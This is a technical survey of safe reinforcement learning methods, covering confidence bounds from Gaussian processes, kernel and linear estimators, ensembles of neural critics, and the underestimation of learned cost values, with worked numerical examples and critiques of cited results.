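SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. It certifies a new setting if the lower safety bound at some certified setting, minus the Lipschitz constant L times the distance between the two, is above the safety threshold. It next tests the certified setting with the widest confidence interval among those that might perform best and those that might expand the certified set. A setting might perform best if its upper performance bound exceeds the highest lower performance bound. A setting is an "expander" if a very good safety reading there would let SafeOpt certify a new neighbour.

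SafeOpt's certified set grows outward from its starting point and cannot cross unsafe settings, so SafeOpt never finds the best region if unsafe settings surround it. Its guarantee compares the result only with the best setting it could have reached safely.

A quadrotor's operator can switch to any certified setting at once, but a rover has to drive to a certified state and may be unable to leave it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) handles this with an algorithm called SNO-MDP (safe near-optimal MDP). It assumes finitely many states and known, deterministic movement, but the agent does not know a state's safety score or reward in advance.

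SNO-MDP maintains two sets of states. A state belongs to the pessimistic safe set if it meets three conditions:

- **Safety:** the lower bound at some state already in the set, minus L times the distance, is at least h.
- **Reachability:** the agent can get there in one step from the previous safe set.
- **Returnability:** the agent can get back to the previous safe set through states that pass the safety test.

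The last condition keeps the rover out of a crater whose flat floor passes the slope test but whose walls are too steep to climb. On a grid where the agent can undo every move, it can return from any state it can reach.

The optimistic safe set uses the same conditions with upper bounds in place of lower ones. It contains every state that might still be safe, while states outside it are unsafe with high probability. The agent moves only within the pessimistic set. It heads for the expander with the widest safety interval, takes measurements on the way, and recomputes both sets. To keep the pessimistic set from shrinking, SNO-MDP intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so if one interval wrongly excludes the true score, every later intersection excludes it too.

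### Planning with bounded rewards

Once the safe set is large enough, the agent stops testing safety and pursues reward within the set. Wachi and Sui compute the value of a state from the upper bound U on immediate reward:

J(s) = max over next states s′ in the safe set of [ U(s′) + γ J(s′) ]

SNO-MDP puts confidence bounds around the immediate reward and the immediate safety score, and computes the reward value from the bounded rewards. It has no cost value Q_c because every state has to be safe. Because movement is known, planning adds no uncertainty, so SNO-MDP has no counterpart to the factor H that DOPE includes for errors in transition probabilities. Errors in the reward still add up. If U is 0.1 too high at every step, J is too high by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99.

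Mapping the whole safe region takes a long time, and much of it may not help the agent earn reward. Wachi and Sui therefore add an early stopping rule. The agent plans as if it could enter every state in the optimistic set, using the lower reward bound for states already certified as safe and the upper bound for all others. If the best plan still stays within the certified states, further safety exploration would not improve it, so the agent switches to maximizing reward. A more practical version weights each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe. This change removes the proof of near-optimal reward but does not affect safety.

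Early stopping raised SNO-MDP's score from 0.49 to 0.78 in a simulation on Martian terrain data, and the practical version of the rule raised it to 0.81. The terrain was a grid of 40 × 30 cells in which slopes above 25° were unsafe, and a score of 1 represents an agent that knew all rewards and slopes in advance. An earlier method that pursues safety and reward together scored 0.59. None of the tested algorithms made an unsafe move, so the experiment distinguishes them only by reward. Wachi and Sui fixed their confidence parameters (2 for safety and 3 for reward) instead of computing them from a norm.

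### A cheaper estimate from nearby measurements

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. The time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann keep the safe sets and the two phases of SNO-MDP but replace the Gaussian process. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, uses the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements near s:

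estimate(s) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / W, with W = Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ depends on the distance between s and the state of measurement i, and is zero beyond a distance λ, the bandwidth. The simplest choice is the box kernel, which gives every measurement within the bandwidth a weight of 1. With V for the sum of the squared weights and |S| for the number of states, the distance from the estimate to either bound is

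Lλ + (R/W) × √(1 + V) × √(2 ln((2|S|/δ) √(1 + V)))

The first term is a bias, which arises because the average includes measurements from up to λ away, where the true value may differ by as much as Lλ. The second term is the effect of noise. Suppose L = 1, λ = 0.5, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with 400 states, a box kernel and 25 measurements within the bandwidth. Then W and V are both 25, the bias is 0.5, the noise term is (0.1/25) × 5.10 × 4.76 = 0.097, and the total is about 0.60. With 100 measurements the noise term falls to 0.049, but the total is still 0.55, and no amount of data brings it below 0.5.

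A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias but leaves fewer measurements to average. On a grid, if the bandwidth is shorter than the distance between cells, only visits to the cell itself count, and the estimate becomes DOPE's per-state average. A state with no measurement within the bandwidth has an infinitely wide interval, and the agent can certify it only by using L and a neighbour's lower bound.

The method is fast because it needs only three running sums for each state: the weighted measurements, the weights and the squared weights. A new measurement changes these sums only for the fixed number of states within the bandwidth, so the update time does not grow with the number of measurements. The safety proof requires a known Lipschitz constant instead of a bound on an RKHS norm, and Murali and colleagues consider the constant easier to estimate from data.

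Extending the bounds to unvisited states makes the agent cautious. In the grid experiments, L is 0.08, the bandwidth λ is 1 and the noise level is 0.04, so the bias Lλ is 0.08. To certify an adjacent cell, the agent must subtract another 0.08 for the distance. After 100 nearby measurements, the estimate must therefore exceed the threshold by about 0.18. The bias also limits the guarantee on reward. Murali and colleagues prove that the final policy's value is within 2b/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where b must be larger than Lλ. At these settings, with γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is more than 16, compared with a total value of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step.

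On a 20 × 20 grid with random rewards and safety scores, CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP found similarly good rewards, and neither entered an unsafe state. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations, but its computing time stayed nearly flat as the number of iterations increased from 50 to 300, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply.

Murali and colleagues also simulated a rover on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, with a slope limit of 29° that made one sixth of the cells unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. Its final policy had a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP's. CoLSafe-MDP never entered an unsafe cell, while SNO-MDP did once.

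The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP, 1,979 against 674. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 are safe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct safe cells and the threefold advantage is doubtful. SNO-MDP also ran with a confidence parameter of 4.1 and a safety length scale of 1, whereas Wachi and Sui set both to 2 in their own grid test. Murali and colleagues say they needed different settings to reproduce the original results, but both changes tend to shrink the set that SNO-MDP can certify. The speed advantage is better supported, since it follows from the way the two estimators work.

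### Linear costs

A linear model generalizes much further from visited states than a kernel does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) describes each state-action pair by a list of m known features φ(s,a), such as speed and load. It assumes that the immediate cost is a weighted sum of these features, c(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), with unknown weights θ, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the same features. The same weights apply to all states, so every measurement helps to bound the cost everywhere.

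Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, estimates θ by regression and surrounds the estimate θ̂ with a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all weights v for which

(v − θ̂)ᵀ A (v − θ̂) ≤ β²

A is a matrix that sums up which features the agent has seen: a small multiple of the identity matrix plus φφᵀ for every past step. The highest cost that any weights in the ellipsoid assign to an action is

upper bound on cost = θ̂·φ + β √(φᵀ A⁻¹ φ)

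For example, if a robot drives 99 steps at full speed without a load, φ = (1, 0) at every step. If the identity matrix has a multiplier of 1, A then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. With β = 2, the margin for any action with features (1, 0) is 0.2, even in a part of the building the robot has never visited. For an action with features (0, 1), a full load at a standstill, the margin is 2. The margin depends on which combinations of features the robot has seen, not on how close it has been to the state.

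An action belongs to the estimated safe set if its upper cost bound is at most the per-step limit τ. Almost no actions would qualify at first, so Amani and colleagues assume that the agent knows one safe action in every state and its cost. SLUCB-QVI then builds the ellipsoid only around the part of θ that this known cost does not determine. Because the known action's cost bound needs no margin for uncertainty, the action always qualifies and the safe set is never empty.

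The agent also needs a way to move gradually from the safe action towards others. Amani and colleagues assume that the features of the available actions are "star-convex": for every action, all mixtures of its features and those of the safe action are also available. Suppose the safe action has a cost of 0, τ is 0.5, and a better action has an upper bound of 1 on its cost. The action halfway between them has an upper bound of 0.5, so the agent can take it, learn from it, and go further next time. If only the original two actions were available, the agent might repeat the safe one forever and learn nothing about the other.

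Unlike SNO-MDP, SLUCB-QVI bounds the reward value directly. Its regression predicts the reward of a step plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds an exploration bonus. Because the agent must choose from a reduced set of actions, the bonus is larger than usual by a factor of 2H/(τ − τ₀) + 1, where τ₀ is the cost of the safe action. As in DOPE, a safe option close to the limit slows learning. SLUCB-QVI still bounds only the immediate cost of each step.

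The regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, and with high probability the agent never exceeds τ. Amani and colleagues tested the algorithm with five features, three steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and τ = 0.5. It never exceeded the limit. An algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward did exceed it, and earned less reward when the multiple was larger. The regret theorem is of little use at this scale, because its main expression is at least 130,000 before constants, while an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of at most 30,000.

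Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found an error in this theorem. The proof uses a step from unconstrained problems, where a small change in the estimated values can change the value of the best action only slightly. Under a cost limit, new data also change which actions the agent may take. Suppose actions are numbers, higher is better, and only those from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1 exist. If 2/3 is the highest action allowed, a tiny rise in its estimated cost can rule it out, and the best remaining action is then 1/3. Star-convexity excludes such gaps, so the result still holds with an extra factor of √log(1/τ) in the regret. The error does not affect the safety guarantee.

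### Weaker starting knowledge

Star-convexity fails in ordinary situations, such as when a car at a junction can safely wait for the traffic to pass or accelerate ahead of it, but not do something in between. Roknilamouki and colleagues replace this condition with a local one that requires freedom of choice only in a small neighbourhood of the safe action and near the limit. Their agent first explores that neighbourhood, where every action is safe, until its estimate of the safe set is stable. In 2,000 episodes of a simulated merging task, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, and the agent never broke its lane-keeping limit. A separate module prevented collisions, so the experiment tests the bounds only on lane keeping. The agent still needs a known safe action in every state.

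In some problems this knowledge is available from the start. In the dosing problem of *Safety by Design*, a dose of zero has no effect and therefore no toxicity, whatever the patient's characteristics. Known limits on the size of the weights and features also permit a positive first dose. For example, if the toxicity limit is 1, the average toxicity of a full dose is at most 1.5, and the noise level is 0.2, then a first dose with half the full effect keeps the actual toxicity within the limit with 95% probability.

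In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) object that, in multi-step problems, assuming every state has a safe action rules out traps. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, allows for states in which every action is unsafe. It needs only one safe subgraph, which is a policy together with all the states it can lead to, each of them safe. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the actions that can lead only to states it has already classified as safe.

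For this, the agent must know in advance which next states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can learn well without this knowledge. The agent may never try the best action if its list of next states for that action wrongly includes an unsafe one, and it may enter an unsafe state that the list omits.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, do not require a known safe action or subgraph. Each state must have a safe action, but the agent does not know which. The cost may be linear or any function with a bounded RKHS norm. Their agent tests actions against the lower cost bound and adds a penalty that grows with past violations, so it tries doubtful actions early. Violations are then unavoidable. For linear costs with m features and H steps per episode, the total overshoot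 after K episodes is at most of order H√(mK), and Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm without prior knowledge can make it grow more slowly than √K. With five features, three steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 670 before constants and logarithms, out of a possible 30,000.

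## Bounds from the disagreement of several neural networks

Visit counts, kernels and linear features each come with a formula for the width of the interval. But in many tasks a robot observes dozens of distance readings at once, and no short list of features predicts the cost. Agents for such tasks use neural networks as critics, which ordinarily return one number for each action and no interval. Many methods therefore train several critics, called an ensemble, and treat the spread of their predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

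### Training the critics

A cost critic predicts Q_c(s,a) from a state and an action. For each recorded step, the training target from the Bellman equation is the observed cost plus γ times the current estimate of the cost still to come. Training adjusts the critic's weights to bring its prediction closer to this target. Because part of the target is an estimate, the critic never trains directly on the true Q_c.

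The members of an ensemble start from different random weights. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five cost critics and also varies their data by dropping each sample from each critic's update with a probability of 20%. In practice, all five still learn from nearly the same data, because *BCPPO* redraws these choices at every update and the critics go through each batch three or four times. A critic therefore misses a given sample entirely with a probability of at most 0.2³, or 0.8%.

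Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, train six cost critics on the same data and compute every target from the average of their estimates. They use only this average, which fluctuates less than a single critic's estimate, while other algorithms also use the spread of the critics' estimates.

### From predictions to a bound

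With M critics that predict Q₁ to Q_M, the mean and standard deviation are

μ = (Q₁ + … + Q_M) / M

σ = √( [(Q₁ − μ)² + … + (Q_M − μ)²] / M )

and the bounds are μ + βσ and μ − βσ.

With two critics, σ is half the difference between them. If they predict 8 and 12, the mean is 10 and the deviation is 2, so a multiplier of +1 returns the larger prediction, 12, and −1 returns the smaller, 8. The widespread habit of taking the smaller of two reward critics is therefore a lower confidence bound with a width multiplier of 1. McCarthy and colleagues go much further in the optimistic direction, with two reward critics and a multiplier of 4 in their navigation tasks. For predictions of 50 and 54, their upper bound is 60. (Their printed formula for the deviation omits the square, without which the terms would always cancel to zero.)

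Suppose the cost limit is 12 and five cost critics predict 7, 8, 9, 10 and 16 for an action. The mean prediction is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.16.

| Rule | Upper bound on cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | 10 | Yes |
| Multiplier 0.5 | 11.6 | Yes |
| Multiplier 1 | 13.2 | No |
| Multiplier 2 | 16.3 | No |
| Highest critic | 16 | No |

The critics and their data are the same in every row, so for bounds of the form μ + βσ, the agent's decision depends only on the multiplier β. The agent accepts the action when β is below about 0.63 and rejects it when β is higher. Near that threshold, the way the software calculates the standard deviation can also change the decision. Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M, which raises σ to 3.54. At β = 0.6, this raises the bound from 11.9 to 12.1, and the agent rejects the action.

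### Taking the most extreme critic

An agent can use the highest cost prediction as its upper bound instead of choosing a multiplier. A larger ensemble then makes the agent more cautious, because each additional critic is another chance of an unusually high prediction. The next table assumes that the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

| Critics | Expected distance from the true mean to the highest critic | Expected σ |
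|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.98 |

As the number of critics M increases, the measured deviation levels off at 1, while the expected extreme keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. Going from 5 to 50 critics nearly doubles the margin, although the agent has no new data. Real critics are correlated, so their extremes grow more slowly in absolute terms.

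A single bad critic can raise the highest-critic bound more than it raises a bound that adds a small multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. If the prediction of 16 in the example rises to 26, the highest-critic bound rises by 10, while the bound with a multiplier of 0.5 rises by about 4. A large multiplier removes this advantage. The highest of M predictions is never more than √(M − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so with five critics, a multiplier of 2 always gives a bound at least as cautious as the highest prediction.

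*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) compared two ways of getting a pessimistic (low) estimate from several pairs of reward critics. One version took the smaller prediction in each pair and averaged over the pairs, and the other took the smallest prediction of all. On a simulated walking task, the first version learned well, but the second never improved much on its initial performance.

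With three pairs of independent critics, the expected shortfall is 0.56 standard deviations for the first version and 1.27 for the second. Both versions also used their estimate in the training targets, where a shortfall carries over from each step to the previous one. With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.1 in every target can grow to about 10. An extreme estimate that would be tolerable for testing an action once can therefore ruin learning when used in the targets.

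### Choosing the multiplier

For a Gaussian process, theory gives a multiplier in terms of the function's norm and the noise. Ensembles of critics have no comparable formula, so researchers usually tune the multiplier. McCarthy and colleagues use 2 for the cost bound in their small maze and 1 in their larger tasks. In one navigation task they tried three multipliers for the lower cost bound, which their agent uses to explore. The limit on the CVaR over the worst half of runs was 10, and the trained agents reached 14.3 with a multiplier of 0.5, 9.6 with 1 and 10.3 with 1.5. McCarthy and colleagues infer that some intermediate value works best, but two of the three settings had only four training runs each, and results varied between runs by about as much as between settings.

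A multiplier that suits one task may not suit another, because the scale of the disagreement differs. Upadhyay (*UNIQ*, 2026) notes that a deviation of 0.5 can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. His agent learns rewards from a fixed dataset, with no cost limit. Subtracting one deviation gave a score of 77.4 on a walking task but only 13.7 on a hopping task. Upadhyay concludes that no single multiplier works everywhere, but his evidence is thin. A multiplier of zero scored higher on both tasks (82.5 and 58.1). Choosing the multiplier separately for each task raised the average over four tasks only from 57.7 to 59.4, with one training run per setting.

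The multiplier may also need to change with the ensemble size. Upadhyay found that five networks disagreed more than three did, which made the agent too pessimistic on the hopping task. For independent predictions, the expected deviation is 0.72 with three networks and 0.84 with five, so adding networks should by itself cause some increase.

Hou and colleagues derive their multiplier from Louis Bachelier's 1900 formula for pricing stock options. They treat the critics' predictions as normally distributed, set a threshold in the upper tail, and compute the expected excess above it. The mean cancels out, leaving a constant times σ. With their settings, the penalty on an action is 0.0022 × σ. Their three parameters, including a confidence level of 95%, affect the agent only through this multiplier. Raising the confidence level to 99% would make the penalty almost seven times smaller, because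 less of the distribution lies above the higher threshold. The confidence level therefore does not indicate how often a bound holds.

### Quantile critics and the worst cases

All the critics so far predict an average. An agent that has to limit CVaR, the average over the worst cases, needs to know how costs vary from run to run. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds this to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network alongside its critics and rewards some randomness in the actions. WCSAC looks for a policy that maximises

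Q_r(s,a) − λ × (CVaR of the cost − d)

The weight λ rises while the CVaR is above the limit d and falls while it is below.

The first version assumed that costs follow a normal distribution. The CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, where the multiple is 2.06 for the worst 5% of runs and 0.80 for the worst half. Unlike β, these multiples follow from the assumed distribution. But the assumption can be badly wrong. On the short path through the guarded maze, the cost is 2 in 85% of runs and 20 in the rest, with a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 6.4. The normal formula gives a CVaR of 18.0 for the worst 5%, below the true value of 20, and 9.8 for the worst half, above the true value of 7.4.

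A later version of WCSAC uses a quantile critic, which predicts the cost at a range of levels. Its prediction at level 0.9, for example, is meant to be the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. To achieve this, training penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles near the point that only one target in ten exceeds. Averaging the predictions at the highest levels gives the CVaR. In the maze, predictions above level 0.85 would settle near 20, so the average over the worst 5% would be about right.

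Rare costs remain hard to learn. If a critic has 32 evenly spaced quantile levels, only two fall in the worst 5%. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the CVaR is at most e/√α, where α is the fraction of worst cases and e is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. For e = 1, the CVaR can be wrong by up to 1.4 for the worst half of cases and by up to 4.5 for the worst 5%. An agent could allow for this error by lowering its cost limit by e/√α, but nobody can compute e without knowing the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues leave the limit unchanged and argue that the error is small because the training loss becomes low. But this loss measures how well the critic fits its own targets, so it can be low even when the targets are wrong.

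McCarthy and colleagues tested the quantile version of WCSAC with a limit of 10 on the CVaR over the worst half of runs. The agent exceeded this limit, reaching 14.3 in a task with fixed obstacles and 25.8 in a harder task with moving ones. Rewriting the CVaR in a form that is easier to optimise reduced these figures to 9.0 and 13.0.

### A bound for each quantile

A single quantile critic describes the randomness of the environment but not its own lack of data. McCarthy and colleagues therefore train several quantile critics. They compute a bound at each quantile level from the mean and deviation across the critics, then average the bounds over the worst levels. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use the same construction. Here is a small case with two critics and four levels:

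| Level | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Mean | σ | Lower bound (β = 1) | Upper bound (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.375 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.625 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.875 | 20 | 28 | 24 | 4 | 20 | 28 |

Over the worst half (the last two rows), the mean is 18, the lower bound is 15 and the upper bound is 21. The action meets a CVaR limit of 16 under the lower bound but exceeds it under the upper bound. The expected cost over all four levels is only 10.5.

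The means in the column range from 2 to 24, and this spread is the aleatoric uncertainty, or how much the cost varies between runs. The epistemic uncertainty is the spread across a row, which shows how much the critics' estimates differ for one part of that distribution.

The order of the steps affects the width of the interval. Suppose the first critic's last two predictions are 10 and 28, and the second critic's are 14 and 24. Each critic then has a CVaR of 19, so a deviation computed from the two CVaRs would be zero. But the deviation at each level is 2, which gives a lower bound of 17 and an upper bound of 21. Computing the bounds level by level never gives a narrower interval than computing each critic's CVaR first, and it gives a wider one whenever the critics predict different tail shapes.

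The two kinds of uncertainty are not perfectly separated. The highest quantiles depend on the few worst runs in the data, so critics can disagree about them simply because training is unstable. Li and colleagues also pool the quantiles of all critics and discard the lowest cost predictions when they compute training targets, because learned costs tend to be too low.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

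Hoeffding's inequality turns a visit count into a bound with a stated failure probability. No such theorem covers an ensemble of critics, because their spread measures how much the outcome of training varies and is calculated without the true cost. With a multiplier of 2, the bound lies two standard deviations above the critics' mean. If the predictions were normally distributed, 2.3% of them would lie above it, while the more general inequality that Hou and colleagues use allows up to 20%. Both figures describe the critics' predictions, so neither limits the probability that the true cost exceeds the bound.

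The critics also share most causes of error. They learn from the same data, which contain no information about hazards the agent has never met. They usually have the same architecture and process the same samples in the same order, so each update tends to push their predictions in similar directions. If their shared target uses an estimate of 3 for the cost to come when the true value is 12, every critic learns the same error, and their disagreement shrinks as they fit the target more closely. Once σ is close to zero, no reasonable multiplier can raise the bound to 12.

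Suppose each critic's error is the sum of a part common to all critics, with standard deviation 3, and an individual part, with standard deviation 1. In a large ensemble, the individual parts average out, but the common error remains in the mean. The critics' spread measures only the individual parts, so σ is about 1. If both parts are normally distributed, the mean plus two deviations exceeds the true cost only about 75% of the time. Adding critics doesn't help, because they would share the same common error.

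Hou and colleagues found that the critics in their own ensembles made strongly correlated predictions, with an average correlation of 0.917. This doesn't prove that the critics share errors, since accurate critics would also agree. In a more informative test, they ran 15 trained policies for 300 episodes, about 224,000 steps, and compared the critics' disagreement at each step with the error of their average prediction. The rank correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement also scored only 0.52 at identifying the largest 10% of errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

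Disagreement did help identify where data was missing. Hou and colleagues retrained the critics without the samples from one region of the data and tested whether disagreement could pick out that region in new episodes. With two different definitions of the region, the scores on the same scale were 0.753 and 0.670, compared with 0.585 and 0.571 when they removed equally many samples at random. Adding noise to the targets did not produce the same effect. Disagreement can thus give some warning of unfamiliar situations without indicating how wrong the ensemble's prediction is.

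Shared targets may be one reason for this gap. Hou and colleagues also trained critics on the summed costs of completed episodes instead of Bellman targets. For one of the two regions, removing the data then raised the rank correlation between disagreement and error by 0.128, compared with only 0.003 with Bellman targets.

### More critics, or more varied ones

Recent experiments give little support for large ensembles. McCarthy and colleagues varied the number of cost critics in WCSAC and their own algorithm, ORAC, on the navigation task with moving obstacles. The table shows the CVaR of the cost after training, with a limit of 10.

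| Cost critics | ORAC, worst half | WCSAC, worst half | ORAC, worst quarter | WCSAC, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 8.2 | 12.0 |

Ensemble size has no consistent effect. Most settings had only four training runs, with large differences between them, so chance could explain much of the pattern. Hou and colleagues compared one, five and ten cost critics. A single critic has no disagreement to measure, and on one task its CVaR varied most between runs, but ten critics were not clearly better than five. Keswani and colleagues found that three pairs of reward critics did better than one, while five and ten pairs added almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues, who only average their cost critics, found that a larger ensemble made the estimate steadier and reduced the cost during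 training, although a single critic already learned stably.

If the critics' errors are mostly shared, making the critics more varied should help more than adding copies. Random priors add a fixed, untrained random network to each critic. During training, each critic learns to cancel its random network where there is data, so the critics differ mainly in unfamiliar regions. The size of these differences depends on the scale of the random networks, which the user has to choose, much like a multiplier. Diverse projections make the critics represent the distribution of outcomes in different ways, such as by quantiles or by probabilities for fixed ranges, so their approximation errors are less likely to coincide. Neither method removes errors that the critics learn from a common target.

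Keswani and colleagues use Langevin sampling, which adds a little random noise to every update of a critic's weights. In theory, the right kind of noise keeps the weights moving among all the values that fit the data well, so that each critic becomes a sample from the range of plausible critics. But they found that this noise gave lower returns and temporary jumps in cost, so they use a simpler form that only approximates the sampling. Reward critics trained this way led to higher final returns and less variable costs than critics trained with a standard optimiser.

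The same noise made cost critics worse. In a walking task, returns fluctuated more and the agent was not consistently safe late in training. In a running task, the cost estimates fluctuated more and took longer to settle. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the precise fitting that the highest cost quantiles require. They therefore train a single cost critic without noise, so their agent has no measure of epistemic uncertainty about cost.

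## Why learned cost estimates come out too low

Critics in an ensemble can share errors, and cost critics tend to share the error of underestimating cost. Random errors alone are enough to cause this, because training pushes the policy towards actions with low predicted cost, and a prediction is often low only because its error happens to be negative.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the estimate for each action is the true cost value plus an error ε that is zero on average. Then

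E[ min over a of (Q_c(s,a) + ε_a) ] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s,a)

The estimate for the action with the lowest true cost is right on average. The minimum estimate over all actions is never higher than this one, and it is lower whenever another action's cost is underestimated by enough.

If five actions all cost 10 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2, the lowest estimate is on average 7.7, because the lowest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations below zero. An agent with a cost limit of 9 would usually find an action that seems to meet it, although none does. With ten actions, the average lowest estimate falls to 6.9. The bias is largest when the actions have nearly equal costs. If one action costs 10 and the other four cost 20, it almost disappears, because errors are very unlikely to change which action has the lowest estimate.

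The Bellman equation carries the error back to earlier states. If the state before this one has no immediate cost and γ is 0.99, its target is too low by 2.3. If that state also has five equally costly actions with fresh errors, the target for the state before it is too low by 4.6. If the same holds there, the target one state further back is too low by 6.8.

In 1993, Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the corresponding overestimation of reward in agents that pick the action with the highest reward estimate. Most agents with neural network critics adjust the policy in small steps that lower the predicted cost, rather than comparing all actions. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to these steps, assuming the estimates are not already too high.

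Old data can make the errors larger. An off-policy agent learns from a replay buffer, a store of steps taken by earlier versions of its policy, so its critics may have little data on the actions it now prefers. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared an off-policy agent's predictions with the average cost of 100 test episodes and found severe underestimation on two tasks. Gao and colleagues also found underestimation in two on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's data. The minimum may not fully explain the underestimation there, because a newly initialised network usually predicts values near zero, so a cost critic tends to start too low and has to learn to predict higher values.

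### An error that sets the multiplier

A reward critic that overestimates the value of every action by 30 can still be useful, because it ranks the best action first. But an agent has to compare its cost estimates with the limit d, so even an error common to all actions can change what it does.

Many algorithms use this comparison to set the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on cost in the agent's objective. WCSAC does this for the CVaR of cost, and other agents do it for expected cost. They alternate between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ based on the estimated cost. Suppose the limit is 10, the true cost is 12 and the estimate is 9. λ should rise, but it falls, and the next policy is trained with less weight on cost. A constant underestimate has the same effect as a higher limit. If the estimate is always 3 too low, λ stops changing only when the estimate reaches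 10, at a true cost of 13.

Discounting shrinks the cost limit, so even a small error in the critic can matter. Li and colleagues convert an episode limit into a limit on the cost value by multiplying it by (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)), where T is the length of the episode. For their navigation tasks, with 400 steps, γ = 0.975 and a limit of 10 per episode, the limit on the cost value is 1.0. If cost is spread evenly over the episode, a critic that underestimates the cost value by 0.5 permits about five extra collisions per episode.

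In tests by McCarthy and colleagues, soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier ended training at average costs of 15.5 and 19.7 on two navigation tasks, against a limit of 10. Underestimated cost would produce this result, but so would other errors in the multiplier. In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe one that occurs even with a perfect critic. The limit applies to a whole episode, but many agents average the cost value over all states in the replay buffer, including states near the end, where little cost remains. If an episode's cost is 16, spread evenly over its steps, the average remaining cost is about 8, so the agent seems to meet the limit of 10. Zhang and colleagues average over starting states instead. Without this change, their agent was far too cautious on a walking task and far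 over the limit on a swimming task.

The multiplier λ also affects the bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a hopping robot with a speed limit at four fixed values of λ. The cost estimates were mostly too high at λ = 0 and too low at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0, nothing pushes the policy towards low predicted cost, so by the minimum argument there should be no bias. Some other error must have raised the estimates. Because λ changes throughout training, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fixed correction cannot suit every stage. Their agent measures the bias and, depending on the result, discards either the lowest or the highest critic estimates when it computes a target.

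### An upper bound in the objective

Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), the algorithm by Wu and colleagues, replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound from an ensemble of critics. It uses this bound to update both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. A factor k scales the bound's width. For most tasks, k is 0.5 and the ensemble has four or six critics.

The next table shows the expected lowest estimate among the same five actions, which each cost 10. Each critic's errors again have a standard deviation of 2.

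| Estimate | Critics' errors independent | All critics make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Mean of six critics | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Upper bound, k = 0.5 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Upper bound, k = 2 | 11.9 | 7.7 |

If the critics' errors are independent, averaging their estimates removes more than half of the bias, and adding a small multiple k of their standard deviation removes most of the rest. No value of k helps when the errors are identical, because the standard deviation is then zero. Real ensembles fall between these two cases. CAL also leaves the bias in the individual critics, because each one still learns from its own target, which doesn't include this margin.

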